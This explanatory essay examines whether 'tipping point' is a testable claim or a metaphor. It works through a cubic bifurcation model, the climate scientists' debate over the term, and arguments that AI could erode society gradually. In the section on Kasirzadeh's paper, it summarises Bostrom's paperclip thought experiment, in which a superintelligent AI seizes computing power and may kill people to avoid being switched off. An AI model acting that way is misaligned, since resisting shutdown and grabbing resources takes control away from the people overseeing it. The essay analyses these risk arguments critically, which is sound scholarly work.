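# Tipping points in arguments about AI catastrophe: testable claim or metaphor

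## What a tipping point is, and five questions to ask of a claim about one

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in a system sustains itself through feedback. Below the threshold, the system changes a little when something pushes on it and recovers when the push stops. Beyond it, feedback keeps the system changing until it settles into a different state, and removing the push may not restore the old one. A common example is a shallow lake that stays clear for years while nutrients wash in from farmland. Past some concentration, the underwater plants die and the water turns murky, which blocks the light that plants need to grow back.

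The term "tipping point" passed from studies of neighbourhoods into ecology and climate science, where mathematicians gave it a precise form. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now use it, along with the related terms "critical threshold", "cascade" and "loss of resilience". Some argue that AI could wear a society down until it collapses, others that AI research could become self-reinforcing, and others that new abilities appear suddenly as AI models grow. The vocabulary may add a testable claim to these arguments, or it may just be a vivid way to say that things could go badly wrong. To tell which, it helps to know what the claim means in the fields that developed it, and one short equation expresses most of that meaning.

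### One equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = h + x - x^3$$

Here x is the state variable, the quantity that tips, and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The driver, h, is the slowly changing influence that pushes the system towards its threshold. Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements*, describe cubic equations of this kind as the common way to model a system that can tip. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (2019) uses one to represent the Atlantic overturning circulation, the Greenland ice sheet and the algae in shallow lakes. The equation reproduces the shape of these systems' behaviour, but its units have no particular meaning.

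The x on the right-hand side is a self-amplifying feedback, a process in which a change causes more change in the same direction. The −x³ term opposes it, weakly when x is small and strongly when x is large. When h = 0, dx/dt is zero at x = −1, 0 and 1, so the system can rest at any of these points. At x = 1.1, dx/dt is −0.23, so x falls back towards 1, and at x = 0.9 it is 0.17, so x rises back towards 1. The state at 1 is therefore stable, and by symmetry so is the one at −1. The state at 0 is unstable because any small displacement grows, with x rising further from 0.1 and falling further from −0.1. The two stable states are like valleys with a ridge between them. They are called alternative stable states because the system can settle in either one under the same driver.

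As h slowly decreases, the upper stable state falls and the unstable state rises until they merge at x = 0.577, when h reaches −0.385 (exactly, minus the square root of 4/27). Below that value of h, neither exists. For positive x, the quantity x − x³ is never larger than 0.385, so once h is more negative than −0.385, no positive x can balance it, and x falls until it reaches the lower state, at about −1.15. In mathematics, a bifurcation is a value of the driver at which the number or stability of the possible states changes. The mirror image of this bifurcation is at h = +0.385, where the lower state disappears.

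Suppose someone notices the fall and puts the driver back to −0.30. The upper state exists again, at 0.79, but the system is in the other valley, at −1.13, and stays there. At h = 0 it rests at −1, although it rested at +1 for the same h before the fall. x jumps back up only when h passes +0.385. This property is called hysteresis, and here it means that the driver has to move twice as far to undo the change as it moved from zero to cause it.

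A system loses resilience long before it reaches the threshold. Resilience here means the size of shock the system can absorb and still return to its earlier state. In the model, it is the distance from the upper state down to the ridge.

| Driver h | Upper state | Unstable state | Downward shock that tips the upper state | Speed of recovery from a small shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
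| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

At h = −0.30 the state x has fallen by about a fifth and the resilience by more than half. At −0.38 x is still nearly two thirds of its starting value, but a shock about a tenth as large as the original one is enough to tip the system. Someone who watches only x sees a gentle decline. The last column, the rate at which a small displacement decays, gives a better warning because the system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. This warning is hard to use in practice because, as Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, many proposed early-warning methods need longer and better records than ecologists have.

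### Threshold, trigger, transition, point of no return

The threshold in the model is h = −0.385, whether or not anything ever crosses it. A trigger is the particular shock that sets off a change. At h = −0.38 a shock of 0.15 sends the system into the lower valley, while at h = 0 the same shock has no lasting effect. The trigger explains why a collapse happened when it did, but the driver, which may have been moving for decades, does more to explain why it happened at all.

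The transition is the change itself, and it takes time. Börner and Dijkstra, in *To tip or not to tip*, complain that people increasingly use "tipping point" for this event and no longer for the threshold. One result is that analysts label the sharpest kink in a time series the tipping point, though the kink generally does not show where the threshold lies. The transition also doesn't have to look abrupt, and even the UN climate panel defines tipping as only "often" abrupt. Ice sheets, for example, are now losing mass quickly by glaciological standards but slowly on the timescale of politics.

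The point of no return comes later than the threshold, sometimes much later. If the model is at rest at h = −0.30, with x at 0.79, and h drops at once to −0.40, slightly past the threshold, x takes about 14.6 units of model time to fall to 0.34. It moves very slowly around x = 0.58, where the terms on the right-hand side nearly cancel. (For scale, a small displacement at h = 0 loses 86% of its size in one unit.) If h returns to −0.30 before x reaches 0.34, the system recovers. After that, −0.30 is no longer enough, but h = 0 would still work until x reaches zero, at about 16 units. If h had dropped to −0.60, x would have reached 0.34 in 1.9 units. So the point of no return depends on how far the driver overshot, how long it stayed there and how far back anyone can push it.

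Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, apply the same reasoning to global warming. If warming peaks at 2 °C but spends only 100 years above 1.5 °C, they expect two to four parts of the climate system to tip, against four to seven if it settles at 2 °C permanently. Their calculation assumes that every threshold works like the one in the cubic model and ignores interactions between the parts, so the difference between the two scenarios is more reliable than the counts. According to Hastings and colleagues, quick action could also rescue coral reefs after they have, in effect, already tipped. However, O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, found that reversing the driver can cause tipping in a system that would not have tipped had the driver stayed at its new level.

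### Three ways over the edge

When h falls slowly past −0.385, the moving driver causes the tipping. This happens however slowly the driver moves, because the state the system was following ceases to exist. A shock can cause tipping without any movement of the driver, by pushing the state over the ridge while both valleys are still there. *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2026), about a system in which heat and sound feed each other, states that the shock must exceed a critical size. A run of small random disturbances can also push the state over the ridge, which the literature calls noise-induced tipping. Tipping can also happen when the driver changes too fast, even if no level of it is dangerous in itself. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2021), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, give the example of a class of nerve cells that tolerate a very high voltage if it builds up slowly but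 fire if it rises quickly. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek study a model of grazing animals that thrive when the growth rate of their food plants rises slowly, but die out when it rises by the same amount too quickly.

The plain cubic cannot tip from speed alone. While both valleys exist, the upper state is always above 0.577 and the ridge always below it, so no jump in h between the two thresholds can put the system on the wrong side. The system can tip, however, if the whole landscape slides sideways fast enough. This slide can be modelled by replacing x with x − s on the right-hand side, keeping h at zero, and letting s grow at a steady speed v. Measured from the moving landscape, with y = x − s, the equation becomes dy/dt = −v + y − y³, which is the original with −v in place of h. If v exceeds 0.385 and the slide lasts long enough, the system drops into the lower valley, though both valleys are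 present at every moment. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) uses this change of variable on a simpler equation to get an exact critical speed. It also notes that real cases can combine several kinds of tipping, so the distinction is more useful for deciding what to measure than for sorting cases.

### Two bad endings without a tipping point

Suppose a town pumps its aquifer faster than rain refills it. The aquifer holds 100 units above the level of the wells and loses 2 a year, so the wells fail in year 50. The failure is sudden and may be a disaster, but the loss doesn't amplify itself. If the town halved the loss from the start, the wells would last 100 years. If it stopped the loss in year 49, the water would stay at that level. In the cubic model, by contrast, x keeps falling after the driver stops if h is already past the threshold.

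The aquifer is easy to mistake for a tipping system, because the shock needed to bring it down also shrinks over time. Emptying the wells takes a leak of 98 units in year 1 and a leak of 2 in year 49. A claim that a smaller shock would now bring a system down is therefore as true of accumulated damage as of tipping. The two differ in how they respond to shocks too small to bring them down. The cubic model recovers, more slowly as it nears the threshold, while the aquifer never regains the lost water.

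Change can also be fast and reversible. UC San Diego's *Bifurcations*, a set of lecture notes, puts a coefficient r in front of the x in the cubic and shows that for negative r the state retraces its path exactly when the driver goes back. With r = −0.2, as h runs from −0.385 to +0.385, about half of the change in x falls within the middle quarter of that range. If the driver moves quickly through this stretch, the graph will look very much like tipping, even though there is only ever one stable state. Börner and Dijkstra point out that an abrupt change may even be a proportionate response to an abrupt driver. They don't require hysteresis for tipping, and count some reversible shifts if a self-amplifying feedback drives them and the new regime lasts. Whether Arctic sea ice counts as a tipping system depends partly on whether hysteresis is required.

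### Five questions

These distinctions reduce to five questions to ask anyone who claims that something has a tipping point. Börner and Dijkstra's study of the Atlantic overturning circulation in a large climate model provides example answers.

1. Which quantity changes state? In their case it is the strength of the current, in millions of cubic metres of water per second. "Society" or "civilisation" is not yet an answer, because nobody can plot it.

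2. What drives it? Here it is the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, with the inflow of fresh water held constant.

3. Which feedback sustains the change? The current carries salt, and salty water is dense enough to sink and keep the current going. A weaker current brings less salt, which weakens it further. Without a loop of this kind the aquifer is the better picture.

4. Where is the threshold, and how did anyone estimate it? The simulations bracket it without giving a single number. At one setting of the freshwater inflow the current recovered under an intermediate-emissions scenario and collapsed under a high one. At a larger inflow it collapsed under the intermediate scenario as well. Speed mattered too: at that larger inflow, carbon dioxide rising by 0.5 parts per million a year left the current standing, and 2.5 a year brought it down.

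5. What would a simpler account predict instead, and which observation would tell the two apart? The simpler account is the null model, the one without a tipping point, which the data must contradict before anyone accepts tipping. Börner and Dijkstra fitted a linear model, in which the response stays proportional to the driver, to the run in which the current recovered. They then asked the same model to predict the high-emissions run. It fell short by more than 5 million cubic metres per second, and the gap did not close. The choice of null model matters a good deal. At the larger freshwater inflow, a linear model with swings lasting decades sorted the runs wrongly into tipping and not tipping, while one with swings lasting centuries got all four right.

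## The dispute among climate scientists over the term

Climate scientists have written about tipping points for about twenty years, and a number of them now want to use the term much less. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025, online December 2024), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that the term covers too many unlike things, suggests a precision that the science lacks and does little to make people act. Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter, who helped bring the term into the field, is its best-known defender. The two sides agree on much of the physics, and both take seriously the possibility that the Atlantic circulation could collapse or that ice sheets could begin a loss nobody could stop. They disagree about whether one term should cover both, and about what the public hears when scientists use it. Writers who apply the term to AI face the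 same questions, but lack the climate models and long records that help climate scientists answer them.

### How the term reached climate science

The first scholarly work on tipping points was about American cities. In 1957 Morton Grodzins described neighbourhoods that went from mostly white to mostly Black once the non-white share of residents passed some level, and in 1971 Thomas Schelling modelled the process. Kopp and colleagues note that later evidence casts doubt on the model even for neighbourhoods. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* popularised the idea in 2000. Grist, an environmental news site, quotes his first reaction to the phrase: "Wow, what if everything has a tipping point?"

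Climate scientists took the term from this popular usage more than from mathematics. In a 2005 lecture to the American Geophysical Union, James Hansen warned of "tipping points beyond which there is no redemption". He later told a state utilities regulator that the emissions of one Iowa coal plant could push the ice sheets past a tipping point. This could be true only if the ice sheets were already at the threshold, since one plant adds very little warming. Hansen also suggested that blocking the plant might tip society towards better climate policy.

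Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber made the same pairing in a short 2007 commentary, writing that climate policy had to tip the economy away from carbon to keep the climate from tipping. They defined a "tipping element", a part of the climate system that can tip, partly by its relevance to policy. They also argued that governments could rule out any strategy that clearly failed to avert the risk. In 2008 Lenton and others published a longer review, in which they conceded that convincingly established tipping points were scarce. They justified the review by pointing to the growing political demand for binding temperature targets and for reasons to support them.

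Someone who looks for a threshold for political reasons may still find a real one, so none of this counts against the physics. But scientists chose the term partly for its effect on an audience, so it is fair to ask whether it has that effect. As early as 2006, *Nature*'s editors warned that talk of tipping points leaned too heavily on very uncertain science and could encourage fatalism. The term spread anyway, and more than 2,200 papers now use it. According to Common Dreams (2019), Lenton and his co-authors wrote that tipping points help to show that the world is in a climate emergency. Lenton added that the striking schoolchildren were right.

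### Four uses of one term

The UN climate panel, the IPCC, defines a tipping point as a "critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The definition is loose. "Often" and "and/or" let in changes that are neither abrupt nor irreversible, and the definition doesn't mention feedback at all. Kopp and colleagues collected four uses from the literature, which I have set beside the question of feedback:

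| Use | What counts as the tipping point | Examples | Does the definition require feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and ecosystems | The IPCC's critical threshold | Collapse of the Atlantic circulation, death of the Amazon rainforest | No, though authors usually assume it |
| Harmful social change | A threshold at which a small change sets off a large, harmful transition | Conflict, polarisation, financial instability | Yes |
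| Beneficial social change | A sensitive point where a small intervention starts self-reinforcing improvement | Electric cars, plant-based diets, less food waste | Yes |
| Limits of adaptation | A level that current ways of managing a risk cannot cope with | Seas higher than a sea wall's design allows, groundwater depletion | No |

Groundwater depletion is a steady loss that ends badly even though no feedback speeds it up. Similarly, the sea does not start rising faster once it has topped a sea wall. Both limits matter a great deal to the people who drink from the well or live behind the wall, but the mathematics of tipping does not help explain them.

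Lenton's side has conceded much of this. In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026), Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, with Lenton as last author, admit that loose usage has led to "conceptual overstretch". They require three properties: self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence, meaning that the change is hard to reverse. If one of these is weak or missing, they would call the change an important transition rather than a tipping point. Under this rule, the sea wall and the aquifer are not tipping points. Manjana Milkoreit, a co-author, had raised the matter in 2023 in *Social tipping points everywhere? Patterns and risks of overuse*.

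In an email to Grist, however, Lenton objected that the critics had misrepresented the efforts he and his colleagues had already made to explain what they meant. He worried that readers could conclude that tipping points don't exist. Kopp told the site that tipping points are not "some inherent property of the world" and that scientists choose to use the framing. Lenton has a point, since some lakes do have two stable states under the same load of nutrients. Kopp does too, since scientists choose whether to group such lakes with the price of solar panels and food waste under one heading.

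### Abrupt, irreversible, self-amplifying

In Gladwell's popular version, a tipping point is both sudden and self-sustaining. Kopp and colleagues reply that these traits don't always occur together in the climate system. The loss of an ice sheet amplifies itself and is irreversible, but it isn't abrupt on human timescales. Arctic summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point proposed in the scientific literature, and reviews still often list it. Yet its area shrinks in proportion to the warming influence, and the loss seems to be reversible. Years earlier, Kopp, Shwom and colleagues (2016) had pointed out that not every climatic threshold causes abrupt change.

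How abruptly a change happens affects how much harm it does. If the sea rises by several metres over many centuries, people can move and rebuild as it rises. The same rise within one or two centuries would be far worse. A label that covers both cases leaves out the speed of the rise, which is what a coastal planner most needs to know.

One answer is to say what "abrupt" is measured against, but tipping-point researchers have not been consistent about this. *Glossary* (Abrams, Lenton and colleagues, 2023), written for the first Global Tipping Points Report, defines an abrupt change as one that is faster than whatever forces it. By that definition, the melting of ice sheets today is not abrupt, because the warming is faster. But in the 2026 paper, Abrams and colleagues call the collapse of an ice sheet over millennia abrupt because ice caps take much longer to form.

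Börner and Dijkstra would drop abruptness and irreversibility from the definition of a tipping point. They observe that a system with inertia can look irreversible even if it responds in strict proportion to its driver. An electric hotplate is an example. If you turn the dial up and then down again, the plate is hotter at any given setting on the way down than on the way up, because its temperature lags behind the dial. A plot of temperature against dial setting would show a loop that resembles hysteresis, though each setting has only one resting temperature.

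The remaining disagreement is over self-amplification, and for sea ice it is easier to settle than it looks. Abrams and colleagues measure a feedback by its loop gain, the amount of further change that one unit of change produces after one trip around the loop. If the gain is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total stays finite. At 1 or above, the change sustains itself. In their sea ice example, 1 °C of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, and the darker water then adds another 0.3 to 0.5 °C, which is a gain of 0.3 to 0.5. Adding up all the rounds (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, for the higher figure) gives a total warming of between 1.4 and 2 °C. Abrams and colleagues are right to call this feedback an amplifier, but it is too weak to cause tipping. At a steady gain below 1, the ice still shrinks in proportion to the warming, as Kopp and colleagues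 say.

The same arithmetic also applies to a beneficial case. Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues (2025), in *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, present solar power as self-amplifying, because the price of panels has fallen by a quarter for each doubling of installed capacity. On that curve, 1% more capacity lowers the price by about 0.4%. For the loop to sustain itself, that 0.4% cut would have to lead buyers to add another 1%, or about 2.4% more capacity for each 1% off the price. This calculation ignores falling interest rates, subsidies and everything else that affects demand, but it turns "solar has tipped" into a claim about a number that economists can estimate. If buyers respond less strongly than that, the loop still increases the capacity that subsidies add, but solar has not tipped.

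### The Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north, and its collapse would bring northwest Europe much harsher winters and disrupt food and water supplies elsewhere. A 2022 review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for collapse, with low confidence, at 4 °C of global warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8.0 °C. Reasons for the uncertainty include limited evidence from past climates, the small number of simulations that tip, and biases in the models (van Westen 2026).

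Kopp and colleagues have a more basic objection than the width of the range. If a threshold exists, they say, the uncertainty about it should come only from ignorance, so two worlds with identical emissions should have the same outcome. But in a NASA climate model, runs with the same path of greenhouse gases sometimes end with the circulation collapsing and sometimes with it recovering. They conclude that the circulation may well have bifurcations, but that no single level of outside influence marks the point where it tips.

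The cubic model from the first section shows how both halves of that conclusion can hold. Suppose random disturbances, which stand in for weather, keep x wandering by about 0.05 around its upper state when h = 0. If the driver is then held at a fixed value for 100 units of model time, the standard formula for escape over a ridge predicts that practically no runs fall into the lower valley at h = −0.20 and fewer than one in ten at −0.30. Most fall at −0.35, although the bifurcation only comes at −0.385. The disturbances determine which runs fall, and the chance of falling rises steeply as the driver nears the bifurcation. The objection therefore rules out a temperature that separates safe from unsafe, but it doesn't rule out tipping. Giving a probability of tipping for each level of the driver is a good way to say where the threshold lies.

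Another complication, Abrams and colleagues point out, is that most systems have a "tipping surface" rather than a single tipping point, because several drivers act at once. They give the Amazon as an example, where temperature, rainfall, the intensity of the dry season and deforestation all matter. For the Atlantic, fresh water and the speed of change matter as well as carbon dioxide. In the simulations that Börner and Dijkstra examined, the current tends to weaken when carbon dioxide rises quickly, but a slow rise over several centuries can strengthen it. Two worlds could therefore reach the same temperature with the circulation weakening in one and strengthening in the other. More research will narrow the part of the range that comes from ignorance, but not the part that comes from leaving out fresh water, speed and chance.

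In 2023 Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen nevertheless used the statistics of past fluctuations to forecast that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century. Such forecasts measure how much a system's recovery from small disturbances has slowed and extend that trend to the point where recovery stops. But Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, warn that a system with no tipping point can also lose resilience.

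In the reversible version of the cubic, which has −0.2 in front of the x and only ever one stable state, the speed of recovery drops from 1.4 to 0.87 to 0.52 as h falls from 0.385 to 0.2 to 0.1. A forecaster who drew a line through the last two values would predict that recovery stops, and the system collapses, at about h = −0.05. But recovery is slowest at h = 0, where its speed is 0.2, and by −0.05 it is back up to 0.33 without any collapse. The measurements were accurate and the trend was real, but the forecaster assumed a bifurcation that wasn't there. A predicted date for the collapse of the Atlantic current therefore needs separate evidence that the current has a second stable state, and Rietkerk and colleagues want researchers to test for one by means other than warning signals.

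The 2025 report puts the Atlantic circulation "at risk of collapse below 2°C". Ritchie and colleagues read the low, central and high estimates in the 2022 review as levels with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the threshold lies below them. A normal curve through the lower two points gives roughly a one in ten chance that the Atlantic threshold is below 2 °C. That is alarming for an event of this size, but readers could easily mistake the report's phrase for a claim that the threshold is 2 °C.

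### Degrees of warming as thresholds

People have made this mistake with the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C target. Governments chose the number largely on evidence about economic harm and the people most at risk, but Kopp and colleagues found many references to "the 1.5 °C tipping point" in scientific papers and the press. Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that the confusion was also common among people at the climate negotiations. The title of the 2022 review added to it by stating that exceeding 1.5 °C could trigger multiple tipping points. But as Kopp and colleagues read it, the review found that the world may already have crossed five thresholds, and that the odds of crossing these and others keep rising with the temperature.

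On the curve for the Atlantic, the chance that the world has passed the threshold is about 5.3% at 1.45 °C of warming and about 6.1% at 1.55 °C, with no jump at 1.5 °C. Even if the circulation has a perfectly sharp threshold, nobody knows where it is, so the risk that a government faces rises smoothly. Elisabeth Gilmore, one of Kopp's co-authors, made a similar point when she said that 1.45 °C is bad and 1.55 °C is worse, as quoted in *Scientists Question the Use of “Tipping Point” Metaphor in Climate Change Discussions* (Golugula, 2024).

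Ritchie and colleagues estimate that one to four parts of the climate system would eventually tip if warming settled at 1.5 °C, seven to ten at about 2.7 °C and ten to thirteen near 4 °C. If warming stayed above 1.5 °C for less than 30 years and peaked below 2.5 °C, the world might avoid tipping any of them. In their calculation, the Greenland ice sheet tips only after an overshoot of more than 10,000 years. They single out a 2022 headline in the *Guardian*, "World on brink of five 'disastrous' climate tipping points", for implying that tipping happens as soon as warming crosses a threshold.

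In the 2025 report, Lenton and colleagues come close to Kopp's position when they write that every fraction of a degree and every year above 1.5 °C matters. But they also write that passing 1.5 °C puts the world in a "danger zone", which suggests a threshold. A reader who remembers only the "danger zone" will expect something to happen at 1.5 °C. Kopp told Grist that if nothing visible happens, people may conclude that the scientists were wrong.

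The boldest claim in the report by Lenton and colleagues is that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point at 1.4 °C of warming, with an "unprecedented dieback". The dieback is not in doubt here, but it doesn't by itself show that the reefs have crossed a threshold, because mass death would also be expected if coral simply died in proportion to the heat. Showing that the reefs have tipped requires evidence of a feedback that keeps a dead reef dead, such as seaweed taking over the space where young corals would settle. It also requires evidence that the reefs wouldn't regrow if the heat returned to its earlier level. The report's editors come close to a prediction on this point when they say that preventing the permanent loss of reefs will require warming to come back down towards 1 °C.

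The single figure of 1.4 °C is a weaker part of the claim. The editors advise reducing overfishing and nutrient pollution to make reefs more resilient, which implies that a well-managed reef and a polluted one have different temperature thresholds. Before the report came out, Kopp and colleagues had argued that focusing on one threshold can hide the variety within ecosystems, citing a 2024 paper on coral reefs among other works. "Many reefs are near or past their thresholds" would be easier to defend than "coral reefs are crossing their tipping point at 1.4 °C". Still, the urgency seems justified. Ritchie and colleagues list coral reefs among the systems most likely to tip during an overshoot, because reefs change fast and leave little time to bring the temperature back down.

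### Whether the term makes people act

Hansen and Lenton hoped that the term would create urgency, and it does attract attention. It is harder to establish whether that attention leads to action, and Kopp and colleagues admit that few studies address the question directly. In one study they cite, a survey of the British public, people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubt that society could respond effectively. In the other, an experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants to read about climate change as a linear process, read about tipping points, or receive no information. The two groups that read something did not differ significantly in how effective they thought action could be, or in how controllable they thought climate change and its catastrophic effects were.

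This is thin evidence for either side. The British result may reflect good judgement, since a change that sustains itself is harder to respond to. The experiment found no sign that tipping points motivate people, but also no sign that they discourage them, which is one of Kopp's main worries. It measured beliefs, not behaviour, and its sample may have been too small to detect a real difference. Kopp and colleagues present their claims about fear and "doomism" as hypotheses for others to test, but say the existing evidence of confusion is strong enough to justify changing the framing. They have a good case on confusion, but not on despair.

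Their other argument, from political science, is that democracies tend to change policy after an event everyone recognises as a crisis, provided someone has a remedy ready. New York City, for example, put money into climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy. Crossing a tipping point rarely produces such an event. "We're never going to stand up and say, 'Today is the day'", Kopp told Grist about the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. *Climate change and tipping points*, from Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, describes the opposite problem. It notes that people took the 2019–20 drought and bushfires as evidence of a tipping point, and that media coverage often hints that such changes are inevitable.

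Lenton replies that, in his experience, the framing can help people understand the risks. His side has also tried to change the tone. In the foreword to the 2025 report, the president of that year's UN climate conference promised to move the story of tipping points "from fear to hope" through solar power and electric cars. That may work better as communication, but it applies the term to both technology markets and ice sheets, and the complaint about definitions began with that kind of broad use.

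### What the critics would change

Kopp and colleagues accept continued use of "tipping point" but ask writers to say whether they mean it loosely, as a last straw or a point of no return, or mean the full theory of feedback and irreversible change. They want researchers to state separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying. For outcomes whose odds nobody can estimate, they suggest the phrase "potential surprises". They would stop trying to fit ice sheets and societies into one theory, and for social change they prefer "leverage points", which draws attention to what people can do. They also want everyone to present 1.5 °C as a policy benchmark.

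Some of this is easy to do, and Abrams and colleagues already do part of it by listing required properties. They reject the advice against a common theory, since their whole paper looks for patterns that climate, ecosystems and societies share. In the short comment *Tipping into Confusion*, Anderies, a sustainability professor at Arizona State University, treats the term as a shorthand like "ecosystem services", with the usual faults of such shorthands.

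"Potential surprises" is also a flawed term, because a surprise can be a single bad year. For Börner and Dijkstra, tipping matters because the system itself drives the change, so people outside it can no longer stop or reverse the change by reducing the pressure on the system. A government that hears only "surprise" may assume that it can wait for the surprise and then respond. Waiting is the wrong plan for a system past its threshold, and a replacement term would have to convey that.

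### Objections that travel with the term

Some of these objections concern only the word. More careful writing would clear up the confusion over 1.5 °C, the two definitions of "abrupt" and the sea wall that counts as a tipping point, without any change to climate models. Other objections concern scientific questions, such as whether the Atlantic circulation has a threshold that anyone can state in degrees, or whether a slowing recovery means that a bifurcation is near. Answering those questions will require longer records and better models, and the answers could go either way.

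Other objections apply to anyone who borrows the term, and these matter most for AI. The word "point" suggests that a definite threshold exists and that someone could in principle find it, even when nobody has tried. When the term is applied to societies, it can also lead people to give the last event too much credit. Kopp and colleagues observe that social changes which look sudden often have roots that go back decades, so an explanation that covers only the final shock leaves out most of the causes. People also disagree about which changes are bad. In 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure on fossil fuels could "reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences", an outcome many climate campaigners would have welcomed.

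If scientists seem to have named an exact threshold and the world crosses it without visible disaster, people take their later warnings less seriously. This risk exists in any field, and it would apply to a forecast that AI will tip society at a stated level of capability.

Kopp and colleagues also propose a test that needs no climate science. They argue that a tipping point is useful for governance only if its proponents can say what someone would do if, and only if, they knew the threshold was about to be crossed. Coastal planners can often pass this test, because some already build rapid ice-sheet collapse into their high-end sea-level projections. For most other climate tipping points, the only proposals are to cut emissions faster, which fails the test because it makes sense with or without a threshold, or to take emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth or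 engineering the ice.

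## Arguments that AI could erode society slowly

Most arguments that AI could end civilisation describe a takeover, in which a system far more capable than people pursues a goal that conflicts with their survival and wins quickly. In a newer group of arguments, AI does limited damage in many places over many years, without a takeover, until people can no longer repair it. The two main examples are Kasirzadeh (2024) and Kulveit and colleagues (2025). *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by Kasirzadeh, describes harms that weaken society until one more shock brings it down, and relies heavily on the vocabulary of tipping points. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes institutions that stop serving people once they no longer depend on people. The outcome it describes is equally bad, but its argument may not need a threshold.

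### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published her paper in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. She counts a risk as existential if it could end in human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential to thrive. On the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, AI would cause one of these outcomes through "abrupt large-scale events." Her main example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips. The system acquires computing power because it helps with almost any goal, and each addition makes the system better at acquiring more. It may kill people to stop them from switching it off or to use the material in their bodies.

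Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken "systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor, and to the growth of nuclear arsenals, in which each weapon adds a little to the danger. These comparisons describe different mechanisms. Warming can push an ice sheet past a threshold beyond which it keeps shrinking by itself, while an extra warhead only makes the danger somewhat greater. Her third comparison, a frog in slowly heating water, also involves no feedback, because the water just gets hotter until the frog cannot survive.

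Kasirzadeh takes her clearest statement of the usual view from Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk. Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in sum. A true existential catastrophe, he writes, must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point where humanity failed. This conflicts with the accumulative hypothesis less than it seems to, because the passage doesn't mention speed and a long decline can still contain a decisive moment. In the cubic model, the driver may move for decades before the state passes the point of no return, and that point would fit Ord's description well. Kasirzadeh's own hypothesis also ends with a single event. She disagrees with the usual view about where the causes lie, and therefore about how early prevention has to start.

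### Four stages and a scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to divide a catastrophe into four stages. The first is a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The bug then propagates to other automated systems that depend on the model. The third stage is a cascade, in which errors grow because each system builds on the flawed output of the last, or because the errors feed back into the systems that produced them. The final stage is a transition, in which the whole system changes state at a critical threshold. She compares this to a glass shattering under rising pressure.

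These stages fit both hypotheses. In the paperclip story, the superintelligent system is the perturbation, and its growing stock of computing power drives the cascade. The hypotheses differ in how many sources there are (one system or many), how far each source reaches, and how quickly the damage grows.

A cascade also doesn't have to end in a transition. The arithmetic is the same as for sea ice feedback. If each failed system brings down 0.8 others on average, one initial failure leads to five in total and the cascade dies out. The argument needs a reason to think that AI raises this average to 1 or more, and listing the stages doesn't provide one.

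Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for Manipulation, Insecurity threats, Surveillance and erosion of Trust, Economic destabilisation, and Rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run most of daily life. Fabricated content has made reasoned public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. People who suspect that someone is always watching have begun to censor themselves.

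Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already destabilised, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, while once-minor faults in AI systems spread into healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

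Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack in her scenario "the tipping point", but she describes a trigger, because the attack hits a society that has already lost its resilience. Earlier in the paper she uses "tipping points" in the stricter sense of thresholds at which small disturbances cause large changes. The difference matters to a government deciding what to protect. Defending the grids would prevent the collapse if the attack were the tipping point, but if it is only a trigger, society would remain as fragile as before, and a pandemic or a banking crisis could bring it down a year later.

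The attack is also too large to illustrate lost resilience well. Kasirzadeh claims that a "modest perturbation" can bring down a weakened society, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents might start wars even in a healthy one. Showing that lost resilience made the difference would require a second version of 2040, in which society suffers the same attack without the unemployment and distrust, and recovers. She does give reasons to expect a difference, since distrust slows repair and unstable markets fall further. The scenario also stops short of an existential catastrophe, ending with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse only a possibility.

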